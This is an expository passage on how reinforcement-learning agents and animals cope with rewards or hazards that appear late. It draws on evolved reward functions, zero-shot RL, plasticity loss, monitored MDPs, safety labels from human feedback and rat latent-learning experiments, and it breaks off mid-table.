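An inherited reward can also be much more general. In a second experiment, a worm sits at the end of one of three short corridors, and after the agent eats it, another appears in one of the other two. The agent cannot see a worm until it reaches it. The best reward function had a coefficient of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions the agent had not recently taken in that place. Agents with this function ate an average of 409 worms in 10,000 steps. Agents that moved at random ate 61, and agents rewarded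 only for eating got stuck and ate about one. The result supports an inherited interest in neglected actions, similar to the bonus in Dyna-Q+, but nothing in this world was poisonous.

The search in the box experiment was close to exhaustive, so it shows which rewards are worth inheriting but not that random mutation would find them.

### Prey that inherit a fear of predators

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, left the search to mutation and selection. Their prey eat food items that appear at random places, and their predators eat prey. At each step, an agent receives the reward

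$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,m + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items or prey eaten and $m$ is how hard the agent pushes itself, as a fraction of the maximum. The last two terms depend on what it sees. $s_{\text{prey}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ measure how close the nearest prey and the nearest predator in view are, from 0 for out of range to 1 for touching. Each agent inherits its four reward coefficients from a single parent, with random mutations. In the first generation the coefficients averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the sight of a predator had almost no effect on the reward.

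Agents inherit none of their parents' learning. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and trains it with PPO. A prey generation lasted about 21,000 steps on average, enough for roughly 20 rounds of training.

First contact with a predator kills these prey, but a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ lets a newborn learn from seeing predators before one catches it. With a coefficient of −20, within the range common in one run, the prey loses 1 point per step when a predator has a closeness reading of 0.5. The newborn does not inherit an escape response, however, and has had no time to learn one if a predator is nearby at its birth.

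Kanagawa and Doya analysed five runs of 10.24 million steps for each setting. In the default setting, the runs covered 473 to 501 generations of prey and 47 to 59 of predators. The table shows the coefficients that evolved in prey, or in the equivalent agents in a world with pitfalls.

| Setting | Runs analysed | Seeing the hazard | Seeing others of their kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 | mostly negative in 3 runs, mostly positive in 2 | positive in most runs |
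| Predators with wider mouths | 5 of 6 | more negative | higher |
| Less food | 5 of 6 | similar to default | negative more often |
| More food | 5 of 13 | mostly positive | negative less often |
| Pitfalls, no predators | 5 of 7 | positive in all 5 | negative in all 5 |

Three of the five runs in the default setting produced fear, meaning a negative coefficient for seeing predators, but a three-to-two split is the most likely outcome if each run goes either way by chance. The coefficient became more negative when predators had wider mouths and could catch prey more easily, which is stronger evidence that predators cause fear.

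In the two runs where prey evolved a liking for the sight of predators, they also evolved a strong liking for being near other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups made individual avoidance less necessary. This is supported by another run, in which the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One had mainly positive coefficients for predators and lived in larger groups. The other had negative coefficients for both predators and other prey, was more often alone, and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The fearful lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps. Grouping therefore seems to have protected prey well enough for a liking for predators to persist for millions of steps, although this does not show that the liking itself was useful.

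The predators were evolving too. In the two runs where most prey liked the sight of predators, the predators' coefficient for seeing prey stayed near zero, perhaps because searching mattered less when prey approached them. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out more generally that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour affects the fitness of others, so the best reward function keeps changing.

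The effect of food is harder to interpret. With more food, there were slightly more predators (about 25 on average, compared with 23), but fewer prey feared them, so fear did not simply increase with the number of predators. Kanagawa and Doya also excluded eight of the 13 runs in this setting because of extinctions, and the remaining five may not be typical.

### Why the pitfalls attracted them

In the last experiment, stationary pits replaced the predators. An agent that fell into a pit lost 10 units of energy, which was as much as ten food items provided and a third to a half of what it needed to breed. Even so, the coefficient for seeing a pit became positive in all five surviving populations.

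The likely reason is that food collected around the pits. New food appeared at random, so it probably accumulated wherever agents ate the least. An agent that approached a pit risked a fall but found more to eat. Many agents died close to pits, while others survived three or four falls. The sight of a pit predicted both food and damage, and agents that liked it apparently left more descendants.

An inherited penalty for seeing pits would have been the most direct protection, but it did not evolve. The reward function has no term for lost energy, so a fall can affect what an agent learns only indirectly, for example by making it more likely to die before its next meal. The idea that selection leaves survivable hazards to individual learning therefore explains this result poorly.

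Kanagawa and Doya attribute the difference to predators hunting, killing and multiplying. However, the pits did none of these things and also had food around them, so the experiment cannot show which factor mattered. Testing pits with no food nearby, or predators that injure without killing, would help separate the explanations.

The results suggest that an inherited aversion is likely to evolve only if avoiding the sight of a hazard saves more offspring than it loses, given whatever other defences are available. Pits may not have produced an aversion because avoiding them meant losing food, and in some runs predators may not have produced one because grouping was protection enough. By the same reasoning, foragers are likely to evolve an inherited aversion to a deadly berry that grows alone, but not to a mildly poisonous one that grows among the best nuts or to one that harms them only after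 they have finished breeding.

### What no ancestor has met

Kanagawa and Doya's predators were present from the first step, so each newborn's lineage had evolved among predators even though the newborn had never met one. If a predator arrived in a world without any, the lineage would have no experience of predators either. Kanagawa and Doya mention Darwin's observation that Galapagos finches, which had evolved without predators, had no fear of humans.

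In the simulation, the coefficient for an absent predator would not stay at zero, because mutations would keep changing it and selection would not remove them. About one mutation in 100 shifts a coefficient by more than 4. If every birth brings a mutation, a rough calculation suggests that half of all family lines would have drifted by more than 5 after 100 generations. Each line would drift in a random direction, so when the predator arrived, some prey would learn to avoid it and others to approach it. Selection could act on this variation immediately. But members of a small population soon share most of their ancestors, so nearly all of them could learn to approach the predator.

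An inherited reward can work for a new thing if the new thing has the feature that the reward responds to. Kanagawa and Doya's agents have a separate sensor reading for predators, so a new species would trigger the inherited fear only if the program classified it as a predator.

Ancestors can also pass on ways of learning. In *Breaching the Bottleneck* (Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024), agents had to reach a target that they saw through a randomly rotated view, so they had to learn how the view related to their movements. Evolved agents learned this 300 times as fast as ordinary reinforcement learners and needed no reward signal to do so. Their advantage comes from built-in assumptions about the type of task. If the target became harmful, such an agent would presumably learn to reach it just as quickly. The networks in *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*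 (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also never received the reward, which only determined which of them reproduced. They still evolved to recognise visual cues associated with it.

A broader preparation is to evolve many different rewards instead of one. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) maintains a population of reward functions written as short programs, each with a policy trained on it. Every policy is scored on every reward. A reward and its policy survive if the policy scores higher on that reward than all the other policies and a random one. A language model called the Planner then uses the scores to select parents and describes a change, and a second language model writes the new reward program. In four simulated environments, with three runs each, the final policies were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the Planner.

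To test whether this variety helps with unfamiliar objectives, Bolouri and colleagues chose ten card tasks before evolution began. They then froze 15 evolved policies and trained another policy to switch between them on each task. After 10,000 training episodes, the switching policy won 62 per cent of comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. It won 53 per cent when the frozen policies came from the version without the Planner.

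The evolved policies therefore shortened learning on objectives that had played no part in their evolution. But the switching policy still needed thousands of episodes with the new reward, so the result does not show that an agent can respond correctly before it has experienced a reward. Survival in *Habitats* also does not depend on avoiding harm. A reward program can persist because a policy learns to satisfy it well, even if the behaviour would not benefit an animal.

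### Random mutation compared with RULE

The direction of each step in RULE depends on the mother's experience, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's mutations have random directions and selection determines which ones spread. No experiment has compared the two methods in the same world, but several differences follow from how they work.

In RULE, raising a coefficient from 0.001 to 1 takes at least 88 upward steps. Without selection, if steps of the same size went up or down at random, a family line would typically take about 7,700 births to move that far. Selection can greatly reduce that number, as can the occasional large mutation in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, but many lineages have to die out in the process.

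Each of Kanagawa and Doya's agents trains its own network on its own rewards, so a prey with a useful fear learns to behave differently from its neighbours, and selection can favour it. Random mutation would not work this way for Bailey's Ents, because they share a policy. Sharing a policy does let Ents forage from birth, whereas a newborn prey has to learn to move.

Mutation and selection are better suited than RULE to creating aversions. Prey that die before breeding leave no descendants, so deaths alone can push the population's average coefficient below zero and keep it there. RULE counts only mothers, and once the mothers avoid the item, it tends to push a negative coefficient back towards zero.

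The closest controlled evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, although their organisms inherit value estimates instead of rewards, and their main experiments include no independent mutation. A child inherits the values its parent was born with, changed only where the parent learned something, so these values contain no information about situations that no ancestor met.

Wu and colleagues tested how inheritance helped by erasing newborns' preferences among actions after the first 512 inherited updates. Only six of 20 populations then filled the grid, compared with all 20 when newborns kept them. When newborns learned four times as fast, all 20 succeeded even with erased preferences. Inheritance helped mainly by sparing each generation slow relearning, so it should matter most for hazards that leave little time to learn.

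Learned updates were not always better than random ones. In one setting with a limit of 1,024 inherited updates, none of the 20 populations with learned updates filled the grid, while 14 with random updates did. The populations with learned updates reached the limit after about 134 rounds on average, compared with 724 for those with random updates. When both kinds of update stopped at 750 rounds instead, all 20 populations with learned updates filled the grid, compared with 18 with random ones, and they took far less time. But they had also made more than three times as many updates by then. A comparison of RULE with random mutation would have the same problem, because both change coefficients only at birth, so the population that breeds faster gets more changes.

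## Experiments with neural-network agents: training first, reward later

An agent can also prepare for a new reward within its own lifetime. A forager that learns early in life how its valley is laid out and what its actions do may respond well when something there becomes valuable. Researchers test this by training a neural network first and introducing a reward later. The results depend heavily on what information about the reward the agent then gets. Some agents receive the new reward function, others have to come across the reward, and some never observe it.

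### When the agent is given the reward function

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an agent must explore to be ready for any reward. The agent first moves around without rewards and records which actions led to which states. It then receives a reward function, possibly one that an opponent designed to be difficult, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from its records without acting again.

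In the first phase, their algorithm creates its own rewards. For each state and each time step in an episode, it gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and runs an ordinary learner to find policies that get there. The agent then repeatedly follows policies drawn at random from this collection, tries random actions at the target states, and records what happens. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's expected reward.

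With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a permitted shortfall of $\epsilon$, the number of episodes needed grows as $S^2A/\epsilon^2$, multiplied by a power of the episode length. If the agent knows the reward function from the start, the number grows only as $SA/\epsilon^2$. In a world with 1,000 states, preparing for every possible reward therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as many episodes as learning one known reward, leaving aside constants and the effect of episode length. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $S$. However, the agent can reuse one round of exploration for any number of reward functions.

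This theory is for worlds small enough to list every state. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, compare methods that do something similar with neural networks. One approach, successor features, separates what a policy leads to from what those things are worth:

$$r = \phi^\top w, \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of a single step, such as picking a red berry, and $w$ gives the worth of each feature. $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The agent can learn $\psi$ without knowing $w$.

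Suppose a forager has learned two policies. The valley route brings a discounted total of 4 red berries and 0.5 blue ones, and the ridge route brings 1 red and 3 blue. If red berries have a reward weight of 1 and blue ones 0, the valley is worth 4 and the ridge 1. When a designer raises the weight of blue berries to 2, the values become 5 and 7, and the forager can switch to the ridge without further training.

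This works for a berry that was present during training but worthless. If blue berries were absent during training, their total is zero on both routes, so no weight on them can change the forager's choice. If they were present but the designer left them out of the features, they have no weight to raise. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that the guarantee of an optimal policy covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

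Forward-backward representations avoid the need to choose features beforehand. They use two networks, $F$ and $B$, each of which produces a list of numbers. During training, the product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)$ learns to approximate how often the agent will visit state $s^+$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, relative to how common $s^+$ is in the training data. The input $z$ selects one of many policies. When a reward function $r$ arrives, the agent computes

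$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[B(s)\,r(s)], \qquad Q_r^*(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the data. The first formula compresses the reward into a short description of the task, and the second gives the value of every action under the best policy for it. If $F$ and $B$ fit perfectly, this is exact for any bounded reward. Real networks use lists of limited length, so they only approximate it. The average also runs over the training data, so a berry that never appeared in the data contributes nothing to $z_r$.

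Di Ventura and colleagues reserve the term "zero-shot" for methods that need no further training or planning once the reward is known, which excludes Jin and colleagues' algorithm. In a small four-room world, they found that the zero-shot methods they tested had similar total errors from different sources. For example, successor features lost accuracy when the features described the reward poorly, while forward-backward representations lost accuracy by compressing future visits. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues for adding an adaptation step that searches the agent's learned policies for a better one. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends forward-backward representations to objectives that are not simple sums of rewards.

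An agent trained in one of these ways can act correctly before it first encounters a reward, but only because someone tells it what is rewarded. Some methods need less information, but something still has to supply reward labels or bring the agent to the reward. Forward-backward methods can estimate $z_r$ from a sample of states labelled with their rewards, and Meinert and colleagues describe a method called VISR that infers the weights after brief exposure to a new reward.

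Jin and colleagues argue that learning the rewards usually takes little extra exploration, because a thorough explorer visits every important state and tries every important action there many times anyway. This assumes that the rewards are already present during exploration. If a reward appears afterwards, the agent can use its records to reach any place, but it has to explore again to find out which one has changed.

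### When the agent has to find the reward

An agent that reaches a new reward may still learn little from it. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that neural networks can gradually lose the ability to distinguish states and fit new targets. The loss was especially clear when rewards were sparse. In some cases, the network's internal representation collapsed and the agent stopped making progress.

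A network can predict a long series of zero rewards perfectly by outputting zero for every input. Distinguishing a berry bush from a bare rock would not improve its predictions, so its internal features for the two may become nearly identical. A reward of 1 at the bush would then raise the estimate for the rock as well. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes this as overfitting to the zero function and concludes that inadequate exploration only partly explains why agents fail when rewards are sparse.

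Both works test a remedy called InFeR, an extra training objective that keeps some quantities computed from the network's features close to their initial values. This preserves distinctions that the rewards seen so far do not require. With InFeR, agents improved on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are hard to reach, even though they still used a simple exploration strategy.

Researchers now usually call the broader problem *loss of plasticity*. *AltNet* (2025) defines a trained network as having lost plasticity if further training cannot improve it as effectively as a freshly initialised one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms identified in earlier work: some units stop responding to any input, the network's weights grow too large, or its features become too similar to one another. These do not always occur together. The survey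 also describes an experiment in which 100 early steps of excessive updating impaired an agent for hundreds of thousands of steps.

Researchers have not agreed on the underlying cause. AltNet calls it unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causal mechanisms mathematically. The latter paper also proposes a remedy that changes how much each training sample counts. Other remedies periodically reset part or all of the network, add a penalty that keeps it trainable, or change its architecture.

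Combining methods that preserve plasticity can make performance worse than using one alone. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. But resets combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure, so slow learning after a new reward appears does not prove that the network has lost plasticity.

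A full reset is a particular problem for dormant rewards because it also erases what the network has learned about the world. AltNet describes an earlier method that reduces this problem by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time, so the others can keep controlling the agent while the reset network learns.

How much these results apply to a dormant reward depends on what else the agent was rewarded for. A forager that never received any reward is at high risk of collapse. A forager that ignored worthless blue berries while earning rewards for red berries and nuts had good reason to keep distinguishing objects, and in the 2022 work on capacity loss, large networks with rich learning signals were more robust. Bailey's Ents were like the second forager, because they received rewards for eating and breeding before any vitamin appeared.

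A trained agent may do worse than a new one simply because it explores less and so finds the new reward less often. To measure learning separately from exploration, an experiment could train both agents' networks on the same recorded encounters with the reward and compare how quickly their predictions improve.

Even a fully plastic network, one that can still learn, may lack information. Meinert and colleagues describe experiments in Forager, a grid world where the agent sees only its surroundings. Methods that preserve plasticity kept the networks trainable but did not compensate for the agents' limited view. A simple running trace of recent rewards substantially improved control.

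### When the agent never observes some rewards

The corridor with the button, where a coin counted but its reward stayed hidden, is a monitored Markov decision process, in which a separate mechanism, the monitor, determines whether the agent observes its reward. Parisi and colleagues had the agent learn a *reward model*, which predicts the reward for each state and action, and use its predictions whenever the real reward was hidden. Their model was a table, so the agent could not predict the reward for a state and action whose reward it had never observed. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the table with a neural network.

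Their agent waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It receives 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In the first experiment, it could observe its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. An agent with a reward model soon stopped observing its reward and performed almost optimally. An agent that treated unobserved rewards as zero kept observing at every step, and one that discarded all experience with unobserved rewards kept observing whenever it watered. Both had learned that watering was worthwhile only when they observed the reward.

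In the second experiment, the agent could observe rewards in the left half of the room but never in the right. In theory, this problem has no solution, because the agent cannot learn from experience whether plants on the right should be watered. The network nevertheless watered plants equally well on both sides, and its prediction error was almost the same (1.004 times as high on the right as on the left). It succeeded because plants on the right did benefit from water. If water had harmed them, the agent would have had the same observations and presumably would have watered them just as often.

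The third experiment tested this by adding cacti to the right half, where watering a cactus brought a hidden penalty of 1. The agent watered cacti about as often as plants. Its prediction error in the unmonitored half was now more than two billion times that in the monitored half, mostly because the model was so accurate in the monitored half. If its predictions stayed between −1 and 1, the squared error could not exceed 4, so the error in the monitored half must have been about two billionths or less.

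The network received different inputs for plants and cacti, coded as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). But the agent had only observed rewards for watering plants and floor, so it had not learned that a 1 in the third position was a warning.

In the last experiment, the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the other half also contained new types with unfamiliar codes. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared the ordinary reward model with two cautious policies based on 500 separately initialised reward models. These models give similar scores to familiar plants but can give different scores to new ones. At each update, the "5-of-10" policy draws ten models and learns from the average of the five that give it the lowest scores. The "1-of-10" policy uses only the model that gives it the lowest score.

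| Type of plant | Waterings per episode with one reward model | 5-of-10, relative to that | 1-of-10, relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| New, (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| New, (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| New, (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| New, (0, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 1) | 0.00 | no change | no change |

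The pattern in the second column can be reproduced by a simple rule in which the predicted reward for watering is the first number minus the third. Plants then score 1 and cacti −1. Of the new types, (1, 0, 0) scores 1, while the others score 0 or −1 and are not worth watering. The network may not have learned exactly this rule, but the example shows how a sensible summary of past experience can predict a positive reward for an unknown object. Mohammedalamen and Bowling make a similar point when they call (1, 0, 0) a "super-plant", because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's.

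The cautious policies watered this type about a fifth as often and watered ordinary plants more. Part of the improvement may come from using many models, since an ensemble is often more accurate than a single network. The two levels of caution also gave similar results, so a policy that averaged all ten models would be a useful comparison.

Caution can make the agent avoid plants it should water. The agent avoids a new plant because its models disagree about it, whether or not the plant would benefit from water, and it could not correct a mistake if the rewards stayed hidden.

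Sometimes an agent can experiment instead of making such guesses. The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight but does not know which metal is heavier. Even if it sees every ball perfectly, it cannot tell whether it is sorting them correctly, but it can weigh one. The essay proves a limit on the reward an agent loses while learning this way, assuming that no mistake is irreversible. It also shows that learning is impossible when no experiment can distinguish two possibilities that have different rewards.

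### Labels on imagined behaviour

Trying a behaviour is a poor way to learn whether it causes serious harm. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that has the agent learn from imagined behaviour instead. ReQueST first learns a model of how the world responds to actions, then uses it to generate short sequences of behaviour. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and ReQueST trains a reward model on these labels.

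The method generates four kinds of sequence: those on which several reward models disagree most, those as different as possible from earlier examples, those with the highest predicted reward, and those with the lowest. The high-reward sequences reveal behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates highly. The low-reward sequences supply examples of danger, which would otherwise be rare in the training data. A further term in the calculation keeps the sequences realistic enough for a person to judge.

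In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. The comparison methods recognised none, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. However, the users were simulated, and the world model learned from random movements, which could be dangerous in a real setting. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) instead trained the world model on the behaviour of a person who already knew how to move safely.

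Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested a related method with real users on a car-racing game. A user drives for a few minutes inside the learned simulation, where crashes do no harm. The user then compares pairs of clips from these drives and can explain a choice by saying that the other clip was unsafe. Getting clips from users' driving took much less computing time than generating them automatically.

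The explanation changes what the reward model learns. The model uses the difference between two clips' total rewards to predict the probability that a user prefers one to the other. In one possible setting, an ordinary preference has a target probability of 0.75, which the model reaches when the difference is about 1.1. A preference based on safety has a target of 1, which no finite difference can reach, so training keeps lowering the unsafe clip's reward. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that such explanations can make driving safer in the respects that users mention, but sometimes worsen performance or other aspects of safety.

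These methods can prepare a response to a danger before the agent first encounters it, but the user has to know what is dangerous and the world model has to be able to generate it. A model trained in a valley without blue berries has no data from which to generate one, so the user would never get to label it.

### Predicting the first response from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict from an agent's training history how it would respond to a new object it had received no information about. They trained 298 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on a different goal. Some mazes also contained an object that had no effect on the reward. After training, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including two shapes that never appeared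 in training, and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Each object had a single score, fitted to some of an agent's choices. In 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. Shape generally affected these choices more than colour did. Features that an agent had learned to pursue in the first stage still attracted it after the second, even if the second goal lacked them.

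To explain such effects, Brown and Young represent an agent by ten numbers $w$, one for each colour and shape, although the real networks have 4.8 million parameters. If an agent trains without distracting objects until it reliably pursues a goal with features $\phi$, their method, *latent policy gradients*, approximates the change as

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi$$

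The matrix $S$ describes how readily each feature gains value and how strongly training on one feature affects others. The quantity $\phi\cdot Sw$ is the goal's current value, and $\tau^{-1}$ is its value at the end of training. Training therefore adds only the value the goal still lacks and spreads it across the goal's features.

Suppose all features learn equally fast without affecting one another, and $\tau^{-1}$ is 2. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red ring is then already worth 1 because of its colour. Training on it adds the 1 needed to reach 2, split equally between red and ring, so the final values are 1.5 for red, 1 for cross and 0.5 for ring. If the agent then meets a blue cross and a blue ring, it will choose the cross in about 62 per cent of the cases where it reaches one of them, although it trained more recently on rings. Training on the red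 ring alone would have given ring a value of 1, but the agent learned less about the ring because it already valued red.

Brown and Young observed the same pattern in their agents, and their full model predicted the agents' choices better than simpler versions did. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages predicted choices almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. All the experiments used mazes and one type of network, with a single training run for each agent.

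The model predicts whether the agent will approach a new reward source, but not whether it should. Whether the agent approaches determines how soon first contact happens. A forager that already likes round berries may also learn less about the unfamiliar colour of a nourishing new round berry than a forager without that liking would.

### Separating earlier learning from quick learning

In most of the experiments with reward-free training, the agent receives a signal when the reward phase begins. Meinert and colleagues propose a test without this signal, run within one continuous life, to distinguish what the agent learned before the reward phase from what it learns quickly during it.

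Their agent lives in a grid world with four kinds of beans. Its food and water levels each start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step. A level affects the reward only when it drops below zero, which takes 1,000 steps if the agent eats nothing that restores it. Until then, the agent can eat a bean that restores water and see its water level rise, but it receives no reward. Meanwhile, it earns up to 1 point per step for staying in slowly moving areas of bright light. The water bean is therefore a dormant reward in a world with other rewards, much like the vitamins in Bailey's experiment. Here, however, the agent can learn what the bean does before it needs one.

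Meinert and colleagues propose to test the agent during its first shortage by recording its first corrective action, whether the first bean it eats is the right kind, how long recovery takes and how large the shortage becomes. The first bean is especially informative because the agent chooses it before any bean has relieved a shortage. An agent that already understands the beans should choose correctly, while a quick learner without that knowledge should have to try several kinds.

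The test still needs a matched control agent, as in the latent-learning experiments with rats. The experimenter would have to control the agents' exposure, for example by letting the beans affect one group's water level from the start and the other's only shortly before the shortage. Sorting agents by how many beans they ate would not be enough, because those that ate more may also have explored more.

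The timing of the early experience matters too. Levels cannot exceed 100, so if an agent eats a bean when full, the bean disappears without a visible effect and the agent learns little. The colours of the beans also vary between regions, so an agent that has moved may no longer recognise the right one. A wrong first choice could therefore mean that the agent never learned what the beans do, forgot, or failed to connect a new colour with a familiar effect. Meinert and colleagues have built a version for human players but leave the comparison of learning agents to future work.

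## Animal experiments: when a reward or a need appears late

Since the 1920s, psychologists have used rats to run the kind of comparison that Meinert and colleagues propose. They let some rats explore a maze with no reward in it, then add food and see how quickly those rats improve compared with rats that had no chance to explore. Rats' needs, such as hunger, thirst and an appetite for salt, also come and go, so an experimenter can make a reward appear late by adding either the food or the need for it.

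### Learning a maze before it contains food

Blodgett (1929) ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end from the first day. A second group found none for the first six days, and a third found none for the first two. Blodgett fed the second and third groups in their home cages some time after each run. Their errors fell little while the maze had no food, but dropped steeply after they first found food there.

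Tolman and Honzik (1930) ran rats through a maze with 14 choice points for more than two weeks. Rats that always found food improved quickly, while rats that never found any kept wandering. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. By the next day, these rats did as well as those that had always been fed in the maze. This is *latent learning*, which is learning that happens without reward and shows in behaviour only once a reward is introduced.

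A simple Q-learner could not improve this fast. Suppose all its estimates start at zero and it updates them only as it moves. The first rewarded run changes the estimate for the last choice, the next run can change the estimate for the choice before that, and so on. In a maze with 14 choice points, the food cannot affect the first choice until the agent has found it at least 14 times. A Dyna-type agent could make this improvement overnight by replaying what it remembers of the maze.

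In a 1960 experiment, Gonzalez and Diamond had rats learn the way to a box before they learned that it was worth reaching. Steven Byrnes describes the experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). The rats first walked down an alley to the box, which was empty. Later, the experimenters put them straight into the box when it was full of food. The next time the rats were in the alley, they ran to the box, although running there had never brought them any food.

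As in the mazes, the rats changed their behaviour only after finding the food.

Bendig (1952) introduced hunger late instead of food. His rats had eaten their fill before they swam through a maze that contained food, so the food was worth little to them. When he tested them hungry, the rats that had been through the maze more often learned the food's location faster. Exposure to a reward source can therefore speed up later learning, even if the animal doesn't need the reward during the exposure.

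Latent learning appeared in 30 of the 48 studies that MacCorquodale and Meehl (1954) counted, so the effect is real but depends on the conditions. Researchers disagreed about whether the early runs were unrewarded. At the end of each run, the experimenter took the rat out of the maze and later fed it, and either event could have worked as a reward. This objection matters more for the claim that animals can learn with no reward at all than for dormant rewards, because the rats still used what they had learned before food was placed in the maze.

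A more relevant doubt is whether the rats that explored the maze had learned its layout or had only become calmer. A rat that is used to being in mazes might learn any maze faster. Giving a control group the same number of days in a different maze would distinguish the two explanations.

### Why familiar things can be harder to learn about

Early exposure can also slow later learning. Lubow and Moore (1959) showed sheep and goats a signal, either a flashing light or a turning rotor, ten times without consequence. They then paired the signal with a mild shock to the leg and counted the pairings needed before the animal lifted its leg in response to the signal alone. The animals needed more pairings for a familiar signal than for a new one. Lubow and Moore called this *latent inhibition*.

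Ordinary value learning does not predict this effect. If the light starts with a value of zero and nothing follows it, there is no prediction error to learn from. After ten presentations its estimated value is still zero, the same as for a light the animal has never seen. The animal must therefore be storing something besides the value.

One candidate is a separate learning rate for each signal. Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed that animals learn more readily about signals whose consequences have recently surprised them. A simple version of this idea updates both the value $V$ and the learning rate $\alpha$:

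$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V), \qquad \alpha \leftarrow 0.8\,\alpha + 0.2\,|r - V|$$

where $r$ is the size of the outcome and both updates use the old value of $V$. Suppose $\alpha$ starts at 0.5 and the shock has a size of 1. For a new light, $V$ reaches 0.5 after one pairing. Ten presentations without a shock reduce $\alpha$ to about 0.05, and $V$ then takes the values 0.05, 0.28 and 0.56 over the first three pairings. The animal needs three shocks to learn what it would otherwise have learned from one, although the handicap shrinks quickly because each shock is a surprise.

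Another explanation is that the animal learns normally but also remembers that the light used to mean nothing, and the two memories compete. On either account, an item that was present but worthless leaves a trace, unlike an item that was absent. In the two-arm example, the same difference arose because unrewarded pulls reduced the agent's optimism, but latent inhibition can occur without any initial optimism.

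It also affects learning about harm. Lubow and Moore's animals were slow to learn that a familiar stimulus now predicted pain. A forager that has passed blue berries every day without consequence might likewise need more bad meals to connect them with illness than one that had never seen them.

Latent learning and latent inhibition are compatible because the animals learned different things. Rats in an empty maze learn how its parts connect, and that knowledge is still correct when the food is added. A goat that sees a harmless light learns that nothing follows it, which is no longer true once the shocks begin.

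### A need the rats had never felt

Laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium because their food contains plenty. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested how 12 rats would respond to a familiar signal when they were short of sodium for the first time.

During training, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater into each rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, predicted a squirt of sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats could not cause or prevent the squirts. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

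Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, and tested them the next day without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and began to sniff, grasp and nibble it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change significantly, which rules out general excitement as an explanation.

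| Day | Rats' bodily state | Response to the salt lever alone |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | normal | avoidance |
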